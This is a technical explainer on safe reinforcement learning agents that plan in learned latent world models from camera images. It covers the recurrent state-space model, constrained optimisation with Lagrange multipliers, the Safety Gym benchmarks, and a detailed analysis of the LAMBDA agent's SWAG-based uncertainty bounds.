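# Safe reinforcement learning agents that plan in learned latent world models from pixels

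## The problem and the parts of a latent world model

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm such as collisions, and limits the total cost the agent may incur. Some safe agents observe their environment only through camera images. They use these images to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, and work out much of their behaviour using its predictions.

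An agent that learns by trial and error can make some of its errors in futures predicted by a world model, where a collision causes no damage. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) makes this case for its agent LAMBDA, on the grounds that algorithms without a model typically need a very large number of real, potentially harmful interactions before they settle on safe behaviour. Some real collisions still occur, because the world model has to learn from recorded experience what leads to one, but the model can help the agent learn more from each.

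LAMBDA took its world model from a line of agents that had no safety constraint. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) and the agent PlaNet. The later agents Dreamer and DreamerV3 kept the RSSM design. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats DreamerV3 as a representative latent world-model framework.

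### A reward to maximise and a cost to limit

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). With a single cost, the problem reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. At step $t$ the environment returns a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness of the environment and the policy, and $d$ is the cost budget, which a human picks. Most of the experiments use an indicator cost, where $c_t = 1$ if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise. A budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps then permits 25 unsafe steps on average, or 2.5% of the steps.

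Because the budget applies only on average, nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 satisfy a budget of 25 exactly. Other constraints rule this out, such as a limit on the probability of a high total, on the average over the worst outcomes, or on the expected cost in each state. Ray, Achiam and Amodei list all of these as possible extensions in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but their benchmark uses the plain expectation, and LAMBDA followed it.

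Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. First, no formula tells a designer before training what size of penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces a reckless agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty does not keep the agent within the safety limit while it is still learning. They also address the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a badly written one yields an agent that is unsafe even when it stays within its cost limit. They reply that people could teach cost functions by example, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over from task to task. Their benchmark experiments do not settle this dispute, because the simulator supplies a correct cost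 at every step.

### What a camera leaves out

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A camera image lacks this property. One frame shows a moving obstacle's position but not its velocity. A forward-facing camera does not show what is behind the robot, and a large box can hide the goal. The agent therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a true state $s_t$ and the agent receives an observation $x_t$ that reveals only part of it.

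A single image may not show everything the agent needs to act safely. For example, whether it is safe to reverse may depend on a frame from twenty steps ago. The agent therefore needs a memory that combines past images and actions into one compact vector, the latent state, which it uses in place of the true state it never observes.

### The recurrent state-space model, step by step

The RSSM's latent state has two parts. The recurrent part $h_t$ carries memory and follows deterministically from what came before. The random part $z_t$ is sampled from a probability distribution. At each time step the model performs four operations.

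1. **Update the memory.** A recurrent network combines the previous latent state with the last action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The new image plays no role yet.
2. **Forecast.** From $h_t$ alone, a small network outputs a distribution over the random part, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$. This is the prior.
3. **Encode the image.** A convolutional network (the standard type for pictures) processes the new image $x_t$, and together with $h_t$ this gives a second distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$. This is the posterior, and during real interaction the model draws $z_t$ from it.
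4. **Read out.** Separate networks, the heads, take $h_t$ and $z_t$ and predict the image, the reward and, in the safe agents, the cost.

Suppose a robot turns left towards a spot where it saw an obstacle a moment ago. The memory $h_t$ still contains information about the obstacle, so the prior puts most of its probability on latents that represent "obstacle ahead". When the new image arrives, the posterior updates these probabilities based on whether the image shows the obstacle.

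In the 2018 work, Hafner and colleagues found that planning suffered when they removed either the deterministic or the random part of the state. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model tends to lose information over many steps because it samples the whole state again at each step.

The random part consists of Gaussian variables in PlaNet and categorical variables in DreamerV3, which is described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Each categorical variable takes one class from a fixed list. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds a safe agent on DreamerV3 with 48 such variables of 48 classes each. For comparison, a 64×64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers.

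### The training loss

The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains the model on short sequences from it. The training procedure minimises a sum over time steps. In the form with a cost term that Huang and colleagues use, with slightly different symbols, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big( & -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
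& + \alpha_p\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big] + \alpha_q\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big] \Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

**Image, reward and cost.** The top line penalises the model when it assigns low probability to the observed image, reward or cost. The image term makes the latent state keep enough detail to reconstruct the image. The reward and cost terms tie it to the two quantities that define the agent's task. Cost is harder to learn because unsafe steps become rarer as the agent improves. LAMBDA (As et al.) treats cost prediction as binary classification and gives unsafe examples extra weight.

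**Forecast.** KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the posterior assigns 90% probability to one of two classes and the prior assigns 50% to each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If the prior also assigns 90% to that class, the divergence is zero. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ holds the distribution inside its brackets fixed, so the term with weight $\alpha_p$ changes only the prior. This trains the model to forecast, from memory, what the encoder will extract from the next image.

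**Regularisation.** The term with weight $\alpha_q$ instead adjusts the encoder so that its latents become easier to forecast. Its weight is 0.1 in both SafeDreamer and DreamerV3, compared with 0.5 and 1 respectively for the forecast term. The weight is kept small because too large a value could lead the encoder to produce latents that never change, which are trivial to predict but useless. DreamerV3 also guards against this by ignoring either KL term whenever it falls below 1 nat, so that training can concentrate on the predictions.

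### Imagined rollouts

Once the model predicts well, the agent can practise in it. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the first Dreamer, set out the procedure that most later agents use. It starts from the latent state of a real, recorded moment. The policy network, or actor, picks an action, and the recurrent network updates $h$. No image exists for this hypothetical step, so the model draws $z$ from the prior. The heads then predict the reward and, in a safe agent, the cost. The cycle repeats, typically 15 times. None of these steps needs the image head, so imagined rollouts take little enough compute to run thousands in parallel.

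LAMBDA simulates 12 million steps for every 1,000 real ones. Each update takes 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps, which give 1,600 latent states, and rolls each state forward 15 steps under each of five versions of the model. The agent makes 100 updates per 1,000-step episode.

### Critics and the view past step 15

Fifteen steps is a short horizon, even when each imagined action covers two simulator steps, as in LAMBDA. A policy optimized only for reward and cost within this horizon would not account for a cost at step 20. The agent therefore trains a reward critic, which predicts the future discounted reward from a latent state under the current policy, and a cost critic, which does the same for cost. "Discounted" means that an amount $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1.

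If cost arrives at a steady rate, then with SafeDreamer's $\gamma = 0.997$, about 96% of the discounted total lies beyond the fifteenth step, and the critics have to estimate that part.

A critic learns from targets that mix the model's predictions with the critic's own estimates. For cost, the TD($\lambda$) target (TD stands for temporal difference) over a rollout of length $H$ is

$$C^{\lambda}_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^{\lambda}_{t+1}\big], \qquad C^{\lambda}_H = V_c(s_H),$$

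where $V_c$ is the cost critic and $s$ now stands for the latent state. The computation runs backwards from the end. Take a rollout of three states, with $\lambda = 0.95$ and, to keep the sums easy, $\gamma = 1$. The predicted costs in the first two states are 0 and 1, and the critic currently puts the future cost of the second state at 2 and of the third at 4. The target for the third state is 4. For the second it is 1 + 4 = 5. For the first it is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.85. The critic had rated the second state at 2, the rollout suggests 5, and training now moves the estimates towards the larger figures. The reward critic works identically.

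The value of $\lambda$ sets how much the target relies on the critic rather than on the model's predictions. At 0, the target uses the critic's estimate one step ahead, and at 1 it uses every predicted step before turning to the critic. At 0.95, over 15 steps, a little under half of the weight falls on the full-rollout estimate. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer with a version that had no critic and found that the critic made performance much less sensitive to rollout length.

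The budget $d$ applies to the undiscounted total cost of an episode, while a critic estimates a discounted total. An agent that incurs a cost of 0.025 per step accumulates 25 over 1,000 steps, but with LAMBDA's cost discount of 0.995, the discounted total is only about 5. Comparing a critic's output with $d$ therefore requires some conversion or tuning, which the agents handle in different ways.

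### Planning in the background and planning on the spot

An agent can use such a model to choose actions in two ways. In background planning, it trains its actor on imagined rollouts between environment steps, then runs the actor once to choose each action. Dreamer and LAMBDA pass gradients back through the model to compute how a small change in each action would alter the predicted returns. DreamerV3 uses a simpler rule that makes an action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate.

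In online planning, the agent searches for a new plan each time it chooses an action. PlaNet does this with the cross-entropy method. It samples many candidate action sequences, predicts the total reward of each in latent space, keeps the best few, and samples new candidates around them. After several rounds, it executes the first action of the resulting plan, receives the next image, and plans again.

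Online planning responds to the latest image but requires computation at every step, and without a critic it ignores rewards beyond its search window. On 20 image-based control tasks, Hafner and colleagues report an average score of 823 for Dreamer after five million steps, against 332 for PlaNet, which plans online. This does not establish which approach is better, because PlaNet had no critic and online planning can use one.

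### Two kinds of uncertainty

All of this assumes that the model is right, and it will not be right everywhere. For example, a robot may have explored all of a room except one corner. Five world models that start from different random weights and train on the same recordings of the room may fit those recordings equally well. Yet three of them may predict that driving into the corner causes a collision with probability 0, and the other two with probability 1, with nothing in the data to favour either group.

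If the robot has passed a doorway a thousand times, and a moving obstacle unpredictably blocks the way half the time, all five models give a collision probability of 0.5.

The doorway is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, randomness that would remain if the model were perfect. The corner is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the choice between models and shrinks as data comes in. One visit to the corner would expose two or three of the five as wrong. A standard identity separates the two. With $\theta$ for the weights of a model,

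$$\mathrm{Var}(c) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(c \mid \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The terms are 0.25 and 0 for the doorway, and 0 and 0.24 for the corner. The totals are almost the same, so distinguishing the two situations requires comparing the models.

A set of models trained for such comparisons is called an ensemble. Usually each member starts from different weights, and often each also trains on a different resampling of the data. Training on the recordings makes the members' predictions similar where the robot has been, but they can differ elsewhere. A cautious agent can then use a pessimistic cost estimate, such as the highest among the members. In the corner, the highest estimate of the collision probability is 1, while the average is 0.4.

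The RSSM's random latent represents several futures according to one set of weights, so it does not solve this problem. Training fits the latent's spread to recorded transitions. There are no recorded transitions in the corner, so the loss does not determine the spread there, and the prior may well be narrow and wrong. An agent with only one of the three models that predict no collision could sample a thousand rollouts into the corner and find no collision in any of them. Hafner and colleagues list the failure to capture several futures and overconfidence outside the training data as separate obstacles to planning with learned models. The random latent addresses the first.

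Optimisation makes the gap worse because a policy trained in the model moves towards whatever the model rates highly, including places it overrates. This is why As and colleagues want the agent to account for uncertainty about the model's weights, especially where a model error could lead to unsafe actions.

Five networks with the same design and training data can all make the same error, so an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. LAMBDA is explicitly based on the assumption that the true dynamics lie among the plausible models, which nobody can check using the models alone. Ensembles of models as large as an RSSM also require a lot of computation, so As and colleagues chose an approximation that requires less.

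### The Lagrange multiplier

The agent still needs some way to hold the cost under $d$. Writing $J_r$ for the expected return and $J_c$ for the expected cost of an episode, the Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda_c \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda_c\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_c$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$)) sets the price of a unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimisation can raise the price without limit and make that policy worthless. If the policy stays under budget, the best price is zero and only the reward counts. In practice the algorithm alternates: it improves the policy at the current price, then adjusts the price by

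$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_c + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Here are three updates with $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting multiplier of 0.50.

| Update | Episode cost | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.01 × 40 = +0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.01 × 10 = +0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.01 × (−10) = −0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose a shortcut gives the robot 3 extra reward and 4 extra cost. With the starting cost weight of 0.50, the shortcut is worth 3 − 0.50 × 4 = +1, so the policy learns to take it. The first update raises the weight to 0.90, which makes the shortcut worth 3 − 0.90 × 4 = −0.6, and the policy learns to avoid it.

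The table also shows the method's main defect, which is that the multiplier rises only after the agent has gone over budget, so violations early in training are part of how the method works. The multiplier can also overshoot, and cost may then swing above and below the budget for a long time. When $J_c$ comes from a cost critic instead of real episodes, the critic may underestimate it, and the multiplier then falls while the robot keeps hitting things.

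Still, the plain Lagrangian method is simple and can sharply reduce violations. Ray and colleagues added it to PPO, a widely used algorithm without a world model, and tested it on 18 tasks. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 1 for both return and budget violation, the Lagrangian version reduced the violation to 0.026, but its return fell to 0.24. Constrained policy optimization, which solves for the constraint analytically at each update, had a violation of 0.593 and a return of 0.784.

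### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Those 18 tasks belong to Safety Gym, and most of the image-based agents use some version of it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announcement presented the suite as a tool for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. The suite has three simulated robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels. Doggo has four legs and must first learn to walk. Each robot has three kinds of task at two levels of danger. The layout changes at random every episode, so memorising a route does not help.

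| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost at level 1 | What level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal areas | Entering hazards (circles on the ground) | More hazards; touching vases (fragile blocks) |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins (moving objects), wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins |
| Push | Pushing a box into a goal area | Entering hazards | More hazards; touching pillars (fixed obstacles) |

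A name such as PointGoal2 combines the robot (Point), the task (Goal) and the level (2). Running every environment takes a lot of computation, so Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six, called SG6: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1.

Their own agents used robot sensors and a simulated lidar instead of a camera. The lidar reports the position of each type of object, even behind an obstacle. The agents of As and colleagues instead received 64×64-pixel colour images from the robot's point of view. Episodes still lasted 1,000 steps, and the budget was still 25. The same tasks are considerably harder with images, so a comparison between an image agent and a lidar agent has to allow for that.

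*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) succeeds Safety Gym. It keeps the Goal, Button and Push tasks, and its additions include a Racecar robot with realistic steering and a racetrack environment. Huang and colleagues give their agents both a forward and a rear view, which removes some of the partial observability that LAMBDA faced. They also cut the budget from 25 to 2.

### Three metrics

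The LAMBDA and SafeDreamer papers both use three measurements that Ray and colleagues proposed. Two of them are the return, which is the average total reward per episode, and the episode cost, which is the average total cost per episode and is compared with the budget. Both papers compute these averages over 10 test episodes during which the agent does not learn.

The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps, $\rho_c = \frac{1}{T_{\text{train}}}\sum_t c_t$. The LAMBDA paper calls it cost regret. It does not depend on how well the finished agent behaves. Multiplied by the episode length, it gives the average cost of a training episode. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode had a cost of 25, exactly the budget, and a rate of 0.040 means that it had a cost of 40.

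Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the budget below every agent that keeps it, and only then compare return and cost rate. To average over several tasks, they normalise each metric against that of an unconstrained PPO agent. They concede that the cost rate is imperfect, because a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a burst of collisions at the start of a very long run can have little effect on the rate.

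## LAMBDA: a Bayesian world model with optimistic reward and pessimistic cost

LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent) was an early attempt to make a Dreamer-style agent stay within a cost budget. Like Dreamer, it plans in the background. It uses an RSSM, an actor and two critics, all updated after each episode. LAMBDA introduced a new way to estimate a policy's reward and cost when several world models fit the recorded data.

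As and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible models and pose the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,p)\le d ,$$

where $J_r(\pi,p)$ and $J_c(\pi,p)$ are the expected return and expected cost of policy $\pi$ if model $p$ is correct. The agent credits a policy with the highest return that any plausible model predicts, and charges it with the highest cost that any plausible model predicts.

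If the true dynamics lie in $\mathcal{P}$, the true cost cannot exceed the pessimistic cost, which is the maximum over $\mathcal{P}$. A policy that keeps the pessimistic cost within budget therefore keeps the true cost within budget too. The optimistic reward encourages exploration. Suppose the agent has no data on one corner of a room, and only one plausible model in five puts the goal there. An agent that averages over the models may never visit the corner, but an optimistic agent will go and find out whether the goal is there.

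Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost conflict in the places the robot has explored least, since an unexplored corner may hold both the goal and a hazard. The Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost against reward. At the start of training, no violations have occurred to raise the multiplier, so optimism tends to dominate.

In their conference slides, As and colleagues call the inner maximisation over all plausible neural networks intractable and replace it with sampling. They draw a few models, evaluate the policy in each, and take the largest values. To sample models, LAMBDA needs a probability distribution over the weights of its world model.

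### Getting a distribution from one training run

LAMBDA gets this distribution from SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) developed for supervised learning. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, computes each update from a small random batch of data. The updates are therefore noisy, and with a high enough learning rate the weights keep moving even after the loss has stopped improving. A weight moves less if the data constrain it tightly, because the loss then rises steeply on either side of its value. SWAG records this movement and treats its spread as uncertainty about the weights.

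The method starts from a trained network and continues training at a constant, high learning rate. At regular intervals it takes a snapshot $\theta_i$ of all the weights and updates two running averages, one of the weights and one of their squares. After $T$ snapshots these give a mean and a variance for every weight:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i,\qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\theta_i^2-\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\Big).$$

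For example, a single weight might have snapshots of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2. The mean is 1.05 and the mean square is 1.115, so the variance is 1.115 − 1.05² = 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.11.

Variances alone miss the way weights move together. Two weights may each vary a lot while their sum stays fixed, because the data determine only the sum. Sampling them independently would then produce networks that fit the data badly. SWAG therefore also stores the last $K$ deviations of the snapshots from the running mean, as the columns of a matrix $\widehat{D}$. A new network comes from the formula

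$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\widehat{D}z_2 ,$$

in which $z_1$ and $z_2$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian noise. The second term perturbs each weight separately, and the third perturbs the whole network along directions in which training actually moved it. The factors of $\sqrt2$ are there because both terms already contain the variance of the weights.

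SWAG assumes a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning agent's recordings change during training, from a robot driving at random to one heading for goals. LAMBDA changes SWAG in two ways. First, it replaces the plain running average with a decaying one, which gives old snapshots less weight. With a decay factor of 0.8, for instance, a snapshot from five intervals ago keeps about a third of its original weight. Second, it replaces the constant learning rate with a cyclic one. The network's weights move away from their current values while the rate is high and settle into new values that fit the data while it is low, so the snapshots cover a wider range of good networks.

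*PIGDreamer* (2025), which introduces a later image-based agent and reruns LAMBDA for comparison, lists the SWAG settings as a burn-in of 500 steps, a period of 200, and 20 stored models. At 100 updates per episode, this gives one snapshot every two episodes, and 20 snapshots span about 40,000 environment steps. The policy, the data and the best-fitting weights may all have shifted over that time. If so, part of the spread that SWAG measures comes from drift in the training target and would exist even if the data left no doubt about the right model. The decaying average reduces this effect but cannot remove it.

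### What SWAG gives up compared with an ensemble

An ensemble of five RSSMs would have taken five times the computation in every model update, while SWAG needs one training run plus some bookkeeping. SWAG does not save memory, since with $K=20$ it stores 22 extra copies of the weights, though Maddox and colleagues point out that these need not be kept in GPU memory. It also does not reduce the computation needed for imagination, because the agent still has to roll out the policy in five models.

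SWAG's drawback is that all its samples come from the neighbourhood of one solution. In tests on image classifiers, Maddox and colleagues found that the distribution was close to Gaussian within a single "basin of attraction", a region of weights from which training leads to the same solution. They also found that the mathematical assumptions behind earlier theory fail for deep networks, so the case for SWAG is mainly empirical. Separately trained members of an ensemble can end in different basins. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which uses an ensemble for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, describes the members as capturing several separate peaks of the distribution over models.

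In the unexplored corner, five separately trained models may split three to two on whether the robot will hit something. SWAG builds its distribution around just one trained model. If that model predicts no collision, the networks sampled around it may well all predict the same, and even the largest of their five cost estimates will be too low if the robot does hit something. A review of uncertainty methods, *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), reports that Multi-SWAG, which fits a SWAG distribution around each member of an ensemble, gives better estimates than SWAG from one run. However, it requires the extra computation that SWAG was chosen to avoid. None of LAMBDA's ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) replaces SWAG with an ensemble, so how much LAMBDA loses by using SWAG is an open question.

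### Five models and two maxima

With the distribution in place, the procedure for estimating the two bounds from one recorded latent state is as follows.

1. Draw a set of world-model weights from the SWAG distribution.
2. Starting from the latent state, roll the current policy forward 15 steps in that model.
3. Compute TD($\lambda$) estimates of reward and cost along the rollout, with the critics covering everything after step 15.
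4. Repeat until there are five rollouts from five models.
5. Return the largest reward estimate and, separately, the largest cost estimate.

The policy is the same in all five rollouts, so differences between them come from the models and from random draws.

As an invented example, suppose the budget is 25, and assume for now that the cost estimates are on the same scale.

| Sampled model | Reward estimate | Cost estimate |
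|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 |

The mean cost is 24.4, so an agent that averages over its models would treat the policy as safe and might let it take a little more risk. LAMBDA instead uses the cost of 31 from model 5, which puts the policy 6 over budget, and increases the penalty on cost. For reward it uses the 14 from model 1, so it evaluates the policy against a combination that none of the models predicts. This is deliberate, because the formal problem has two separate maximisations.

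To satisfy the constraint, the policy has to bring the largest of the five cost estimates down to 25. If all five shrink in proportion, their mean is then about 19.7. If that mean is correct, the agent leaves about a fifth of its budget unused. The Safe SLAC paper, which introduced the next agent in this line, criticizes LAMBDA for this.

The maximum over five sampled models can also fall short of the true maximum over $\mathcal{P}$. If a tenth of the probability lies on models that predict a crash, five draws miss all of them 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). LAMBDA draws fresh models at every update, so about four updates out of ten include a model that predicts the crash, and the gradient then pushes the policy away from it. These updates discourage crashing, but they do not give the guarantee that solving the formal problem would, even if the true dynamics are among the plausible models.

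### Does the maximum measure ignorance or luck?

Each of the five estimates comes from a single rollout, so it depends on chance as well as on the model's predicted probabilities. At the doorway that a moving obstacle blocks half the time, every model gives the correct collision probability of 0.5. Yet if each rollout randomly draws "blocked" or "clear", at least one of the five contains a collision 97% of the time ($1-0.5^5$). In the corner, where two in five models predict a certain collision, at least one of the five sampled models predicts a collision 92% of the time ($1-0.6^5$). LAMBDA's bound is therefore nearly the same in both places, although more data would help only in the corner.

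The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. If five models agree perfectly and the estimates from single rollouts follow a normal distribution, the largest of the five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over the 1,600 starting states does not remove this excess, because the procedure takes the maximum at each state before averaging.

The doorway example probably exaggerates the effect, because LAMBDA's cost head outputs a probability and its cost critic predicts an average, both of which smooth out some of the randomness. Chance still enters through the random part of the latent state and the policy's random actions, and its effect depends on how much they determine the outcome. The procedure does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

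One remedy would be to average many rollouts in each model before taking the maximum across models. With 20 rollouts per model, the doorway estimates would cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and the largest would average about 0.63. The largest estimate for the corner would still be 1 whenever the sample included a model that predicts a collision. Averaging 20 rollouts per model would require 20 times as many simulated steps.

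Another remedy is to compare only the models' average predictions. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) measures uncertainty as

$$U(s,a)=\mathrm{std}\big(\{\mu_{\theta^n}(s,a)\}_{n=1}^{N}\big),$$

the standard deviation of the mean predictions of $N$ models for the same state and action. Applied to collision probabilities, it gives 0 at the doorway and about 0.49 in the corner. A safe agent can add a multiple of such a term to its predicted cost. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does so in its theory for world models, and *ActSafe* (2024), which has the same first author as LAMBDA, uses an explicit uncertainty term with an adjustable pessimism parameter.

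How much the mixture harms LAMBDA depends on the bound. In the cost bound, it makes the agent more careful than an expected-cost budget requires, which may suit someone worried about the occasional very bad episode. In the reward bound, it adds a bonus for places where reward is merely unpredictable. Exploration does not remove this bonus, because the randomness remains however often the robot visits.

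### An episode budget and a discounted critic

LAMBDA's cost budget is an undiscounted total, but its critic estimates a discounted total, and the paper gives no formula for converting between them. The invented table put both on one scale.

If cost arrives at a steady rate, the natural conversion is

$$d_\gamma\approx\frac{d}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions in an episode and $\gamma_c$ the cost discount. LAMBDA repeats every action for two simulator steps, so a 1,000-step episode has 500 decisions. With $\gamma_c=0.995$, and with the costs of the two simulator steps added together, a budget of 25 becomes 25/500 × 200 = 10. (The figure of about 5 in the previous section assumed one decision per simulator step.) An implementation that compared the critic's output directly with 25 would permit a steady 0.125 per decision, or 62.5 per episode, which is two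 and a half times the budget.

LAMBDA's finished policies stay under 25, so its threshold was tight enough on these tasks. The gap matters more when researchers rerun the agent in a different setting. Huang and colleagues reran LAMBDA with their budget of 2. *PIGDreamer* used the same budget but changed the action repeat from 2 to 4 and kept the other hyperparameters. Under the steady-rate conversion, a budget of 2 becomes a discounted value of 0.8 with an action repeat of 2, and 1.6 with an action repeat of 4. At that scale, a small error in the cost critic can change whether the agent treats its policy as safe.

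### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA enforces the budget with a variant of the Lagrangian method that reacts sooner to a violation. Write $g=J_c-d$ for the amount by which the pessimistic cost exceeds the budget, and $\lambda_k$ for the multiplier after $k$ updates. The ordinary method lets the inner minimisation choose any multiplier, which makes the objective jump to minus infinity as soon as $g$ is positive. The augmented Lagrangian adds a charge for moving the multiplier far from its last value:

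$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda_c\ge0}\;\Big[J_r-\lambda_c\,g+\frac{1}{2\mu}(\lambda_c-\lambda_k)^2\Big].$$

The number $\mu>0$ controls how freely the multiplier can move. For a fixed policy, the minimisation over $\lambda_c$ is a quadratic problem with an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives $-g+(\lambda_c-\lambda_k)/\mu=0$, and hence $\lambda_c=\lambda_k+\mu g$. If this is negative, the best permitted value is 0. The multiplier update is therefore

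$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\mu g).$$

Substituting the solution back into the objective leaves $J_r-\Psi$, with the penalty

$$\Psi=\begin{cases}\lambda_k\,g+\dfrac{\mu}{2}g^2 & \text{if }\lambda_k+\mu g\ge0,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The LAMBDA paper prints the proximity term with a factor of $1/\mu$, and *PIGDreamer* repeats it. That factor would give an update of $\lambda_k+\mu g/2$, but the update the LAMBDA paper uses requires $1/(2\mu)$, as above.

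The multiplier rule has the same form as the ordinary one, with $\mu$ as the step size, but the policy update weights cost differently. The ordinary method keeps the weight on cost at $\lambda_k$ during this update. In the augmented version, the weight is the slope of $\Psi$ with respect to cost, $\lambda_k+\mu g$, which is already the next multiplier. This weight rises in proportion to the current violation and falls as the violation shrinks, which helps damp the swings above and below the budget.

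With the same invented estimates, $\lambda_k=0.50$ and $\mu=0.02$, LAMBDA's maximum of 31 gives $g=6$, so $\Psi=3+0.36=3.36$ and the multiplier rises to 0.62, which makes the agent more careful. An agent that used the mean of the same five rollouts, 24.4, would have $g=-0.6$ and become slightly less careful, as its multiplier would fall to 0.488. If the largest estimate were 0, because the policy hit nothing in any of the five rollouts, $g$ would be −25, the multiplier would fall to 0, and cost would drop out of the policy's objective until the largest estimate exceeded the budget of 25.

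The method requires that $\mu$ never decrease over training, so that violations are penalized more and more heavily. But the hyperparameter table in the LAMBDA paper describes multiplying $\mu$ by $10^{-5}$, which would reduce it to almost zero at the first update. Multiplying by $1+10^{-5}$ per update would be consistent with the text. If that reading is right, $\mu$ grows only about 2.7-fold over the 100,000 updates of a million-step run, and the increase in the penalty has little effect.

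### Gradients through the model

The actor now has a single objective, the optimistic return minus the penalty on the pessimistic cost. LAMBDA improves the actor by differentiating this objective through the imagined rollout. Each action affects all later latent states, and through them the predicted costs and the critic's estimate at the end. Every step is computed by a differentiable neural network, so the chain rule gives the effect of the first action on these predictions.

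Suppose, as an invented example with one-dimensional states, that raising the throttle by one unit increases the next latent state by 0.5, each unit of increase in that state raises the following state by 0.9, and each unit of increase in the following state adds 2 to the predicted cost. The derivative of the predicted cost with respect to the throttle is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, so reducing the throttle by 0.1 lowers the predicted cost by about 0.09. An agent without a differentiable model would have to discover this by trying different throttle settings and comparing the outcomes.

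Gradients can pass through the random draws in a rollout because the model computes each Gaussian latent as a mean plus a standard deviation times a noise value. It holds the noise fixed and differentiates through the mean and standard deviation. The actor samples its actions the same way.

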